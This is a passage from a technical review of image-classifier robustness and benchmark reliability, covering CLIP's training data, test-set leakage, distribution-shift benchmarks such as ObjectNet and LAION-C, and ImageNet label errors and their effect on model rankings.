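CLIP may have been more robust because it had more training images, different training images, captions to learn from, a different training objective, or written class names at test time. Dataset size was already an unlikely cause, because earlier experiments had shown that training on a random fraction of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves models on the same line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift.

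To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed one set of images with both labels and captions. Many of ImageNet's pictures come from Flickr, where the original titles, descriptions and tags are often still available. The researchers recovered this text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images and called the result ImageNet-Captions. For 94% of these images, the text contains the image's class name. They then trained one network on the images and captions, using CLIP's approach, and an ordinary classifier on the same images and their labels.

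The caption-trained model stayed roughly on the line for ordinary ImageNet models. But it scored only 31.5% on ImageNet, 9.1% on ObjectNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and a modest advantage from captions would be hard to detect at accuracies so close to zero. However, *Interpreting CLIP* also reports that models trained on web collections show effective robustness and models trained on ImageNet-Captions do not.

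In the reverse experiment, Fang and colleagues first trained a network on 15 million images from YFCC, the Flickr collection, without their captions. They then labeled a picture "church" if its caption contained that word, did the same for ImageNet's other classes, and used these labels to train an ordinary classifier. It performed about as well as a CLIP model trained on the same pictures, although no part of it had learned to process language.

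Together these experiments are good evidence that the images matter more than the captions. Captions help indirectly, because they let researchers train on images that nobody has labelled. Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to more diverse training images, but their comparisons can't show that diversity is the cause. Web data is more diverse than ImageNet, and it also contains more pictures that resemble the shifted test sets.

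### Copies of the test images

The most direct kind of resemblance is a test image that is also in the training data. Test sets collected from the web are especially exposed to such leaks, since a crawl of the web can collect the same pictures. (Barbu and colleagues put a red border around ObjectNet's images to help people find leaked copies.)

A developer can remove copies of test images before training, but only for tests that already exist. OpenAI's researchers instead left them in CLIP's training data, counted the overlap and estimated how much it changed the scores. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes that outsiders can't verify this analysis because the data is not public. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises the method, which assumes that the overlapping images are otherwise like the rest of the test set. If the copied images are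 unusually easy, for instance, the method will overestimate how much copying raised the scores.

LAION-400M is a public web collection, so researchers can check it for near-copies of test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) represented every image by its CLIP vector and counted the test images that had an almost identical training image.

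| Test set | Share with a near-duplicate in LAION-400M (%) | Share with a near-duplicate in ImageNet's training images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.1 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet validation | 0.14 | 2.67 |

Leakage therefore affects the old benchmark too. It favours web-trained models on the sketches and ImageNet-trained models on the standard test.

Copies can only inflate a score so much. If a share *q* of test images have copies, and copying raises accuracy on those images from *A*₀ to *A*₁, the overall score rises by

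$$q\,(A_1 - A_0)$$

Copies of test images in the training data could raise accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by no more than 3.1 points, even if every copy turned a wrong answer into a right one. A LAION-trained CLIP model scored up to 69% on sketches with a copy in its training data and about 49% on the whole test set. If copying caused that entire difference, it would add about 0.6 points to overall accuracy. Web-trained models beat ImageNet-trained ones on the sketches by far more than that.

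### Removing the closest matches

A training image can help without being a copy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the similarity between two images by the cosine of the angle between their CLIP vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way. For a test image *t* and training set *D*, what matters is the most similar training image:

$$s(t, D) = \max_{x \in D}\, \cos\big(v(t), v(x)\big)$$

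Sketches whose closest match had a similarity of 0.38 were classified with 35% accuracy, about half the accuracy for copied sketches. The close matches may not explain the whole gap, because a typical drawing of a cat will have more of them on the web than an unusual one and is probably easier to recognise anyway. Measuring their contribution requires removing them from the training data and retraining the model.

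Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with a deduplicated set of 200 million LAION images and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they found the closest ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was closer. The remaining data was as dissimilar to the test set as ImageNet is. They trained a small CLIP network from scratch on each version of the data.

| Training data | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
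|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet, 201 million images | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Without 8.3 million images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Without 0.3 million images close to ObjectNet | 68.8 | 50.1 | 72.8 | 43.7 |
| Without 12.4 million images close to any of six test sets | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

An ordinary ImageNet model with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet would score roughly 14% on the sketches, while the web-trained model scored 44.8% after the deletion. Its advantage fell from about 36 points before the deletion to 31 after it, so the closest matches account for only about 15% of the original advantage.

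ObjectNet's photographs are about as similar to their closest matches in LAION as to their closest matches in ImageNet. So there were few closer LAION images to delete, and deleting them made almost no difference to the ObjectNet score. Close matches, at least when similarity is measured with CLIP's own vectors, don't explain why web-trained models do better on ObjectNet.

The same team also deleted images in the opposite order, starting with those least like the test sets. A model trained on the 100 million images closest to six ImageNet-type tests did about as well on those tests as one trained on all 200 million. Training on this subset takes less compute, but because the team selected it by similarity to the test images, scores on those six tests are no longer independent of the training data selection. Anyone who uses the subset should report accuracy on other tests.

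### Removing a whole style

Deleting the training sketches that most resemble a test sketch of a dog still leaves sketches of cats, cars and differently drawn dogs. A model can learn from these how lines on white paper stand for objects. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) therefore tries to remove all drawings from the training data.

They distinguished the two styles mainly by texture. Pictures with fine texture, including photographs and high-quality computer renderings, counted as natural. Those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, counted as renditions. Anything in between was classed as ambiguous. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand and trained classifiers on most of these to sort the rest, keeping only images classified with confidence. This gave them 57 million natural images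 and 16 million renditions. They also removed pictures of the wrong style from the test sets. In several sets, these made up at least 5% of the images.

They then trained the same small CLIP network on three sets of 57 million images. The scores are averages over five natural and seven rendition test sets, after cleaning.

| Training data | Natural test images (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
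| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the others, and its accuracy on natural images was no lower. The second row matters most because its training set differs from the natural set only in having renditions in place of some natural images, whereas a random LAION sample also contains ambiguous pictures. Some renditions may have slipped into the natural set, since about 5% of the LAION test pictures that the classifier accepted as natural had a different label. If so, the true effect is larger.

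Networks that started with more natural images needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. But a few renditions improved that accuracy more than many extra photographs did.

The 2023 and 2024 measurements by Mayilvahanan and colleagues are compatible, although they describe the 2024 result as a direct challenge to their 2023 paper. At the classifiers' strictest setting, at least 7.9% of the original 200 million images were renditions, as were at least 6.4% of those left after the 2023 deletions. The count fell from about 15.8 million to 12.0 million, so three-quarters of the clear renditions had stayed in the training data. In 2023 the team had warned that sketches of other objects remained and that they were not measuring performance on an unseen style.

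The two papers differ on why CLIP does well. In 2023 the team suggested that CLIP had learned features that generalise better because its training data was large and varied. The later experiment makes this unlikely to be the main reason CLIP does well on drawings, since training on 57 million varied photographs did not make up for a lack of drawings.

Models trained only on natural images kept CLIP's effective robustness on ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, so it doesn't depend on drawings. It may come from variety in general, or from web photographs that share the clutter and odd angles of the tests, but this is still unsettled. Separating the two explanations would require labelling LAION's photographs by pose, removing the unusual ones and retraining, and poses are harder to sort than styles. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues made a similar point about ImageNet-A, whose difficult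 photographs share no obvious feature that a program could filter out.

The loss on renditions was about the same at every training size from 4 to 57 million images, which suggests that more data of the same kind won't fix it. But current web-trained models are trained on billions of images, so applying this result to them means extrapolating about 40-fold.

### ObjectNet with 113 or 313 classes

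In 2019, ImageNet-trained models scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet's photographs than on ImageNet's. Web-trained models have since scored far higher on ObjectNet. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the zero-shot classification performance of their largest model, which Meta released, with that of SigLIP 2, a similar model from Google.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes (%) | ObjectNet, all 313 classes (%) |
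|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder G | 85.4 | 88.2 | 79.0 |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | 85.0 | 88.0 | 78.1 |

Both models score higher on the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet than on ImageNet itself. This doesn't prove that strange poses and backgrounds have become harmless, because the shared classes are household objects, while ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many dog breeds that are hard to tell apart. Barbu and colleagues compared ObjectNet with ImageNet's pictures of the same classes. A current comparison should do the same, using one list of class names for both sets of pictures.

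The Meta model's score falls by 9.2 points when the number of classes rises from 113 to 313. Part of the drop could come from the longer list of names. A model that correctly chooses "mug" from mug, plate and chair may choose "measuring cup" once that option is added. If the wording of the old names stays the same, extra names cannot correct a zero-shot model's mistakes on the original photographs, so they can lower accuracy on those photographs but not raise it. The 200 added classes may also be harder to recognise, perhaps because their objects are rarer on the web, smaller, or more alike.

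The published totals fit either explanation. Of ObjectNet's 50,000 photographs, 18,574 belong to the shared classes. The extreme cases below for the Meta model are calculated, not measured, and assume that every photograph counts equally.

| Photographs, scored with all 313 names | Only the longer list matters (%) | Only the objects matter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The 113 shared classes | 79.0 | 88.2 |
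| The other 200 classes | 79.0 | 73.6 |
| All photographs | 79.0 | 79.0 |

Scoring the photographs of the shared classes again with all 313 names would give the real values. The drop from 88.2% is the effect of the longer list on those photographs. The remaining difference between the two groups of photographs comes from the added classes, but it still combines the effects of objects that are hard to see and names that are easily confused. Repeatedly scoring each photograph with its correct name and 112 others, drawn at random each time, would give both groups lists of equal length with fewer near-synonyms. Both analyses need only the models' stored scores for each image and name.

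The number of classes also affects whether models look different. Each score on the 113 classes has a standard error of about 0.24 points, so the 0.2-point difference between the two models could easily be sampling error. On all 313 classes, the models differ by 0.9 points, and each score has a standard error of about 0.18 points.

Changes to training have also contributed to the progress, alongside better data. Bolya and colleagues kept the same 2.3 billion image-text pairs but added heavy random cropping, changes in brightness and colour, and mirror images to training. This raised ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with an average of 0.7 points across six tests. They also trained an intermediate version further on frames from 17 million videos, paired with the videos' titles and descriptions. ObjectNet accuracy rose from 85.8% to 87.1%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed about the same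 (83.3% and 83.2%). Videos may show objects from more angles than photographs people choose to share, which would explain the difference, but the captions also changed.

### LAION-C's artificial distortions

The corruptions in ImageNet-C, such as blur, noise and compression, were absent or rare in ImageNet but are common on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions for *LAION-C* that they expected to be rare even on the web. They applied each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes, such as birds, boats and chairs, which produced more than 130,000 images.

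One large web-trained network was retrained on 336,000 other ImageNet pictures with the same distortions, to check that the distorted objects were still recognisable in principle.

| Distortion | What it does | Accuracy before retraining (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as bent vertical segments | 51.2 | 93.6 |
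| Glitched | Shifts horizontal strips and colour channels | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a grid | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | Covers parts of the object with patches from other images | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C to models trained on LAION. They easily found LAION images that looked like ImageNet-C's, models scored lower on LAION-C, and LAION-C was farther from LAION in Fréchet inception distance (about 70, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C).

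Low accuracy is poor evidence of unfamiliarity, because some images, such as photographs taken in near-darkness, are hard to classify however many similar ones a model has trained on. Li and colleagues tested candidate distortions on current models, kept those that were challenging enough, and set the maximum strength so that either people or one standard network would do no better than guessing. Since they chose the distortions to produce low scores, those scores don't prove that the distortions are unfamiliar.

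The Fréchet distance has a different weakness, because it compares only the averages and spreads of the two sets. For a single feature with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is

$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$$

A large distance between a test set and the training data shows that the test set differs from most of the training images, but the training data may still contain many images like it. Suppose a feature averages 0 in photographs and 5 in drawings, with a standard deviation of 1 within each, and 8% of the training images are drawings. The training set then has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 1.7. A test set of photographs is at a distance of about 0.6 from the training set, and a test set of drawings is at about 21.6, even though a training set of 200 million images would include 16 million drawings.

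Searching LAION for the closest match to each distorted image would test familiarity more directly. Retraining on the distortions also provides evidence, because it should have helped little if the network had already learned to cope with them. Accuracy rose by 42 points with vertical lines. The smallest gain was 9.6 points, for the luminance checkerboard, where accuracy was already high. This suggests that some of the six distortions were much less familiar than others, although the gains may have come partly from learning quirks of the distortion programs that help with nothing else.

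Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials. People saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The most accurate person and the most accurate model did about equally well on mosaics, glitched pictures and vertical lines, and people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model was far more accurate than the best person.

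The finding that the best models match the best people is fairly safe. Comparing the best of each group usually favours the larger group, which here is the models, but luck raises the top human scores more than the top model scores. If the trials were spread evenly, each person had only about 20 for each combination of distortion and strength. At 50% accuracy, the luckiest of 19 equally good people would then appear to score about 70%. The models were scored on thousands of images per combination, so luck adds little to their results.

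How the models do it is less clear. Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same images. It is 1 if they always do and 0 if their failures overlap no more than chance would predict. Between models and people, it ranged from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues suspect that models use the visible background, among other cues. A model could then use the surrounding sky to name a bird hidden by stickers, and would fail if the bird were indoors.

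No camera produces a mosaic of unrelated photographs, so a deployed system is unlikely to meet the distortions in LAION-C. The dataset is meant to stand in for challenges that nobody has foreseen, which works only if robustness to one strange distortion carries over to others. Taori and colleagues found, however, that robustness to altered images predicted little about robustness to new photographs.

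### Vision-language models with undisclosed training data

"Out-of-distribution" is harder to define for vision-language models, because they have no fixed list of classes and companies rarely disclose the images used to train them. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition based on what such training probably neglects. An object counts as out-of-distribution if it is not among the main things in the picture and has little to do with them, as could be true of a bottle at the edge of a street scene. It also counts if it looks unlike a usual example of its class, as a crushed bottle could.

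Lin and colleagues used two older image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to decide which objects count as unfamiliar. They took labelled pictures from four public datasets of everyday and driving scenes, and each model scored how well a picture matched the name of an object in it. A model flagged the object if its score was low or another class scored higher. Objects flagged by one model form the easier set, and those flagged by both form the harder set. People checked samples of the result. The benchmark includes questions about whether the picture contains the object and whether it does *not* contain it, so always answering "yes" scores 50%.

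| Model | Unflagged (%) | Flagged by one model (%) | Flagged by both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |

GPT-4o scored 42 points above chance on unflagged objects and 15 points above on the hardest ones. Many models also missed objects more often than they hallucinated them, and missing an object is the more dangerous error in a car. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by less than GPT-4o's, even though LLaVA-NeXT is built on CLIP and selecting pictures by CLIP's failures could have been unfair to models built on it.

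These results show that the models overlook inconspicuous objects, but they do not show that the objects are out-of-distribution. Small bottles in the background are common in ordinary photographs, so they are probably common in the training data, even if captions seldom mention them. For proprietary models, Lin and colleagues use the fall in accuracy as evidence, which again treats difficulty as unfamiliarity. For open models, they report that the benchmark's picture-text pairs overlap very little with the training data, but this would distinguish the flagged pairs only if the unflagged ones overlapped much more.

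The same problem arises with results for the newest models. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports zero-shot scores on 24 visual tasks, including matching shapes, completing jigsaws and imagining how paper folds. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the part labelled in-distribution and 80.6% on the part labelled out-of-distribution. Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. The models were tested without first training on the benchmark's in-distribution examples, so the labels don't describe what was familiar to them. The out-of-distribution part may simply be harder. Showing that it was less familiar would take an experiment like those on LAION, in which researchers control the training data.

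## What does a score near the top of a benchmark mean?

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) lists several image classifiers that scored between 90.5% and 91.0% on ImageNet. A benchmark is saturated when scores are too close to its ceiling to separate better models from worse ones, and that ceiling may be below 100%. Scores can bunch together because the models have more or less solved the task, but also because some labels are wrong or name only one of several objects, or because some images don't contain enough information for anyone to decide what they show. Models can also gain points by learning a dataset's quirks, such as which of two objects in a picture is usually labeled.

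### How many of ImageNet's labels are wrong?

The workers who checked ImageNet's pictures considered only one class at a time, so they could accept "quill" for a picture of a feather boa. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) therefore showed people several candidate labels together.

"Are we done with ImageNet?" relabeled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a set of labels called ReaL, which accepts more than one answer where an image shows several objects. The paper took candidate labels from six varied models, whose proposals covered 97% of the labels that five experts had given to a sample of 256 images. It kept the original label for about half of the validation images, where every model agreed with it. For the other 24,889, five raters judged each candidate, and a statistical method combined their answers while allowing for each rater's error rate.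 The paper discarded 3,163 images for which no label survived.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to choose which ImageNet validation images to check. The algorithm used a ResNet-50's predictions to estimate how often one class is mislabelled as another, then flagged 5,440 images whose labels looked doubtful. Five Mechanical Turk workers checked each one. Fewer than three workers agreed that the original label alone was right for 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the validation set.

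Experts then found problems with 16% of a sample of images that the algorithm had not flagged, so Northcutt and colleagues estimated that the true error rate was closer to 20%. But in more than half of those cases, the original label was correct and a second label also applied. Excluding such images, their expert review implies that about 9% of the labels are wrong.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) did the most thorough relabelling so far in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven annotators, trained by the team, drew boxes around every object that stood out at first sight. The annotators studied related classes together and could consult models' suggestions. The team found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes, and that a third of all images show objects from more than one class.

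Even careful relabellings disagree. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found that ReaL and the labels from Volkov and colleagues agree for only 86% of images on whether the original label is right. Some images may be impossible to label correctly without outside information. Volkov and colleagues changed one "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a nearly identical snake, after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A model that names the wrong snake is mistaken, but the picture may not show enough to tell the two species apart.

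### The label ceiling

Suppose a share *e* of a test set's labels is wrong. Let *a* be the share of correctly labelled images on which a model gives the original label, and let *r* be the share of wrongly labelled images on which it repeats the wrong label. Its measured accuracy is

$$A = (1-e)\,a + e\,r$$

If a fraction *e* of a benchmark's test labels is wrong, a perfect recognizer scores at most 1 − *e*, because its answers never match the wrong labels. Any model that scores higher must be reproducing some of the labeling errors.

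Volkov and colleagues counted 6,036 wrong labels among ImageNet's 50,000, so a model that classified every image correctly would score 87.9%. Greedy Soups, one of the models Vasudevan and colleagues examined, scores 90.9%. Even if it made no mistakes on correctly labelled images, it would have to predict about a quarter of the wrong labels to score that high.

The published scores for EVA-02, a more recent network, allow a closer estimate. Excluding images with no valid class leaves 48,114 labels, of which 4,150 are wrong, so a perfect recognizer would score 91.4%. EVA-02 scores 91.3%, yet judged by the new labels, it misclassifies about 3% of the correctly labelled images. It can therefore match the original label on at most 42,570 of those images, while its score requires about 43,940 matches in all. The remaining 1,370 must be matches with wrong labels, so EVA-02 repeats at least a third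 of the wrong labels, about as often as it corrects them.

A model that repeats a labeling error didn't necessarily learn it from the dataset. It may mistake a sidewinder for a horned viper for the same reason the original annotators did. Images with several correct labels provide clearer evidence, because a model that hasn't learned ImageNet's labeling patterns should not systematically favor the label ImageNet uses.

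Beyer and colleagues calculated the score of an "unbiased oracle" that picks one of an image's correct labels at random. Most pictures of desktop computers also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so the oracle's pick matches the benchmark's label for only 29.9% of that class. Noisy Student, one of the best models in 2020, scored 71.1%. The top models beat the oracle across 253 classes of this kind.

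Some of that knowledge may concern what the pictures show. A photograph of a whole workstation may be more likely to be labeled "desktop computer", and a close-up of a screen "monitor". Knowing this helps little where people label such scenes differently. ImageNet's own labels are inconsistent. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 validation images also appear in the training set, each under a different label. In the sample they could check, about two-thirds of those training labels were also valid.

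When models learn such preferences, progress can look faster than it is. Among the weaker half of the models that Beyer and colleagues tested, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half. If the stronger models had improved only by recognizing more objects, their ReaL accuracy should have risen about as fast as their ImageNet accuracy. Two of them predicted the ReaL labels better than ImageNet's own labels did (90.5% compared with 90.0%).

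### The remaining mistakes, checked by hand

Models still make real mistakes on ImageNet. Vasudevan and colleagues formed a panel of five to examine every apparent mistake that ViT-3B, a large classifier, made on 20,000 images for which experts had already listed several valid labels. The panel decided that 298 of the 676 mistakes were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the labels, which raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%.

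In 64% of the other 378 mistakes, the model confused similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. In another 14%, the object was not in any ImageNet class but resembled one, as when the model called a chinchilla a hamster. The panel blamed misleading cues for 14% and unusual examples of a class for 8%. It rated about 40% of the mistakes "major", meaning that a person who understood the classes would find the answer obviously wrong. In one of these, the model labeled a picture of dough "jigsaw puzzle".

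Near the top of a benchmark, reviewing the labels can matter more than changing the model. Greedy Soups initially had 341 apparent mistakes, 37 fewer than ViT-3B. The panel then reviewed the answers it had not seen before and accepted or excused 92 of them, which increased the lead from 37 to 129.

This kind of review has its own bias, which tends to raise scores. The panel checked only answers that the existing labels marked as wrong, so it could not find cases where a model had earned credit by repeating a wrong label.

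The same study compares models with people on 1,000 images. The best of five expert labellers from an earlier study scored 97.4%, ViT-3B 97.8% and Greedy Soups 98.6%. Greedy Soups' lead came from animals and other organisms, on which it scored 98.4% and the labeller 95.4%. On objects, the labeller was slightly ahead, 99.0% to 98.8%. The model therefore beat the labeller mainly at telling species and breeds apart, which few people have learned to do.

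### Do corrected labels change the order of models?

Northcutt and colleagues found that the ranking of 34 ImageNet models stayed essentially the same when they corrected or removed the label errors they had confirmed. But on the 1,428 images where workers agreed on a different label, the order almost reversed. NASNet fell from first with the original labels to 29th with the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models learn the patterns in the labelling errors more closely.

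How the images were selected may explain part of this reversal. Predictions from a ResNet-50 determined which images were flagged, and workers chose between the original label and the alternative ResNet-50 favoured. An image could therefore enter the corrected group only if ResNet-50 had favoured its new label. This gives an advantage to ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to second, and probably to similar networks.

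The relabelling by Volkov and colleagues does not depend on one network in this way, and it changes the ranking of some models. The last column below includes only images that have a single labelled class and whose old and new labels agree.

| Model | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) | One class, labels agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 96.9 |
| EffNet-L2 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
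| EffNetV2 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 93.8 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7 | 89.0 | 94.2 |
| DINOv3 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 94.1 |
| SigLIP2 | 85.8 | 88.4 | 93.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 80.9 |

With the new labels, SigLIP2 overtakes both DINOv3 and EffNetV2. SigLIP2 learned from images and captions, whereas the classifiers it overtakes learned from ImageNet's labels and could have learned their systematic quirks. DINOv3 is still ahead of SigLIP2 on the clean images in the last column, so the change in order comes from the images with several objects or a wrong original label.

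SigLIP2's gain may also come from how the pictures were relabelled. The annotators could see the top 20 predictions of OpenCLIP, a model of the same general type, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these may have influenced the annotators' decisions. If so, the new labels would favour CLIP-type models on the doubtful pictures, which are the ones that changed the ranking. Having annotators label even a few hundred of these pictures without seeing any predictions could show whether this happened.

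### Keeping only the images that a model gets wrong

Adversarial filtering can make a saturated benchmark harder by keeping only the images that a chosen model gets wrong. The best-known result is *ImageNet-A*. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built it by downloading photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and removing those that ResNet-50 classifiers recognized. It also removed any photograph for which either of two networks gave the correct class a probability above 15%. The finished set has 7,500 images in 200 of ImageNet's classes.

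This filtering produces the bend that Taori and colleagues found in ImageNet-A scores. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet do little better than chance, while more accurate ones improve very quickly. A simple model shows why. Imagine that images run from easy to hard and that each network recognizes everything up to its own level. If the filtering network has accuracy *A*₀ before filtering, a network with accuracy *A* will afterwards score

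$$A_{\text{filtered}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0}\right)$$

For *A*₀ = 80%, networks with accuracies of 70% and 80% both score zero on the filtered images, one with 85% scores 25%, and one with 90% scores 50%. Above 80%, each point gained on the original images becomes five points on the filtered ones, although the filter hasn't changed the networks' abilities. Real networks don't all fail on the same images, so networks at or below 80% can still get a few filtered images right.

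Because networks differ in this way, ImageNet-A, like CounterAnimal, is biased against the kind of network used to build it and is not a fair sample of difficult photographs. ImageNet-M shows how much selection can distort a comparison. It contains 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made major mistakes. ViT-3B, one of the four, gets none right, and Greedy Soups, another, gets 19. Most older networks, as far back as AlexNet in 2012, get between 10 and 25.

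A filter can also collect wrong labels, because a model that names the object correctly in a mislabelled picture counts as having failed. Guo measured this by running filters on ImageNet's validation images, whose errors are known from the new relabelling. Let π be the share of wrong labels before filtering, *f* the share of all images that the filter keeps, and *c* the share of wrongly labelled images that it keeps. The share of wrong labels afterwards is

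$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

In Guo's data, 11.1% of all labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among the images that one ResNet-50 misclassifies, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers misclassify. The strictest filter keeps only those 1,892 images, or 3.8% of the total. By the formula, it keeps about 21% of the wrongly labelled images but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the images it keeps show one correctly labelled object that every model misclassifies, which is what a dataset builder wants.

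ImageNet-A seems to have avoided most of this problem, probably because people picked out clear photographs of single objects after the filtering. One annotator, who did not see any model's answers, judged 10% of its labels to be wrong (95% interval 5–16%), which is no more than in ImageNet. But the annotator could not decide on 60 of the 200 images, so the true figure could be well outside that range.

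Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 5.8% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong. They took the share of images on which two strong models agree with each other but not with the label, and subtracted the rate at which the same models are jointly wrong on ImageNet. This assumes that the models are no more likely to share a mistake on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, which is doubtful because people collected ImageNet-A's images for having fooled a network.

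ImageNet-A was hard for only a few years. In 2025, Bolya and colleagues reported 92.6% accuracy on it for their largest Perception Encoder. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the ceiling is about 90%, with a range of 84% to 95% based on the interval around the annotator's estimate. A model can exceed the ceiling without having learned the labellers' habits, because it chooses among only 200 classes. If none of them matches a mislabelled object, the wrong label may be the closest option. In any case, ImageNet-A is no longer of much use for ranking the best models.

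ImageNet-Hard has more serious label problems. It consists of images that one CLIP model failed to classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of them come from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32% of those have no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo added the newly found classes to the accepted answers, the best model's accuracy on that half rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When he accepted *only* classes that are present in the picture, and left out pictures with none, it rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the model no longer got credit for repeating wrong labels that the first method still accepted.

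With the stricter scoring, none of the top ten models moved by more than two places. But label corrections can change a conclusion about robustness. Across all of ImageNet-Hard, they raised the average effective robustness of 22 zero-shot models from −3.7 points to +2.1. Many of those corrections came from two vision-language models acting as judges. On the half of the dataset that people had relabelled, the average rose from −12.5 points to −8.4 but stayed negative.

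Filtering is more useful for finding images that people should check. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers misclassify and kept the 444 for which both relabellings agree that the labelled object is the only one present. Models not used in the filtering scored 22% on the 5,735 images and 44% on the 444. The 444 images are still difficult, and errors on them are much less likely to come from wrong or ambiguous labels.

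### Letting people decide what is hard

Researchers can also measure an image's difficulty without a model. *How hard can it be?* (2017) did this for 11,540 PASCAL VOC images by timing how long people took to decide whether an object of a given class was present. Clutter and small or partly hidden objects can lengthen the search, but response times also include the time it takes to decide and press a key.

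In 2023, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues showed people pictures for times ranging from a small fraction of a second to ten seconds and asked them to name the object in each. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest exposure at which most people name the object correctly. This time measures the image's difficulty, from easy images that people recognize in a brief flash to hard ones that take them seconds.

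"How hard are computer vision datasets? Calibrating dataset difficulty to viewing time" measures an image's difficulty by how long people need to see it to recognize the object. It found that ImageNet and ObjectNet both have too few hard images. People recognize most of ObjectNet's photographs quickly, even though the dataset shows objects in odd positions. Models did much worse on the images that people needed longer to recognize.

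A benchmark score depends on the mix of easy and hard images in the test set. Suppose two models both recognize 98% of easy images, but one recognizes 50% of hard images and the other 70%. If 90% of the test set is easy, they score 93.2% and 95.2%, so a 20-point difference on hard images becomes a two-point difference overall. Reporting accuracy separately for each level of difficulty would show the larger difference. Images that people cannot recognize even with plenty of time need a separate check, since their labels may be wrong.

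Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each test-taker together. A common version gives model *j* the following probability of classifying image *i* correctly:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(s_j-t_i)}}$$

Here *s* is the model's skill and *t* is the image's difficulty, as in the model that Recht and colleagues used to explain why networks' accuracies fall on a line. The new term, *a*, is the image's discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates more skilled models from less skilled ones. An image that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, provides almost no information about which model is better.

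If better models do worse on an image, its discrimination is negative, and its label is worth checking. This check would miss many of ImageNet's errors, though, because the top-ranked model matched the wrong labels more often than any other model on the mislabelled images that Northcutt and colleagues corrected. Such images have positive discrimination, so they look like good test questions. Difficulty estimated from models' answers also depends on which models are tested, just as the contents of ImageNet-A depend on ResNet-50.

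### Comparing mistakes when accuracy is equal

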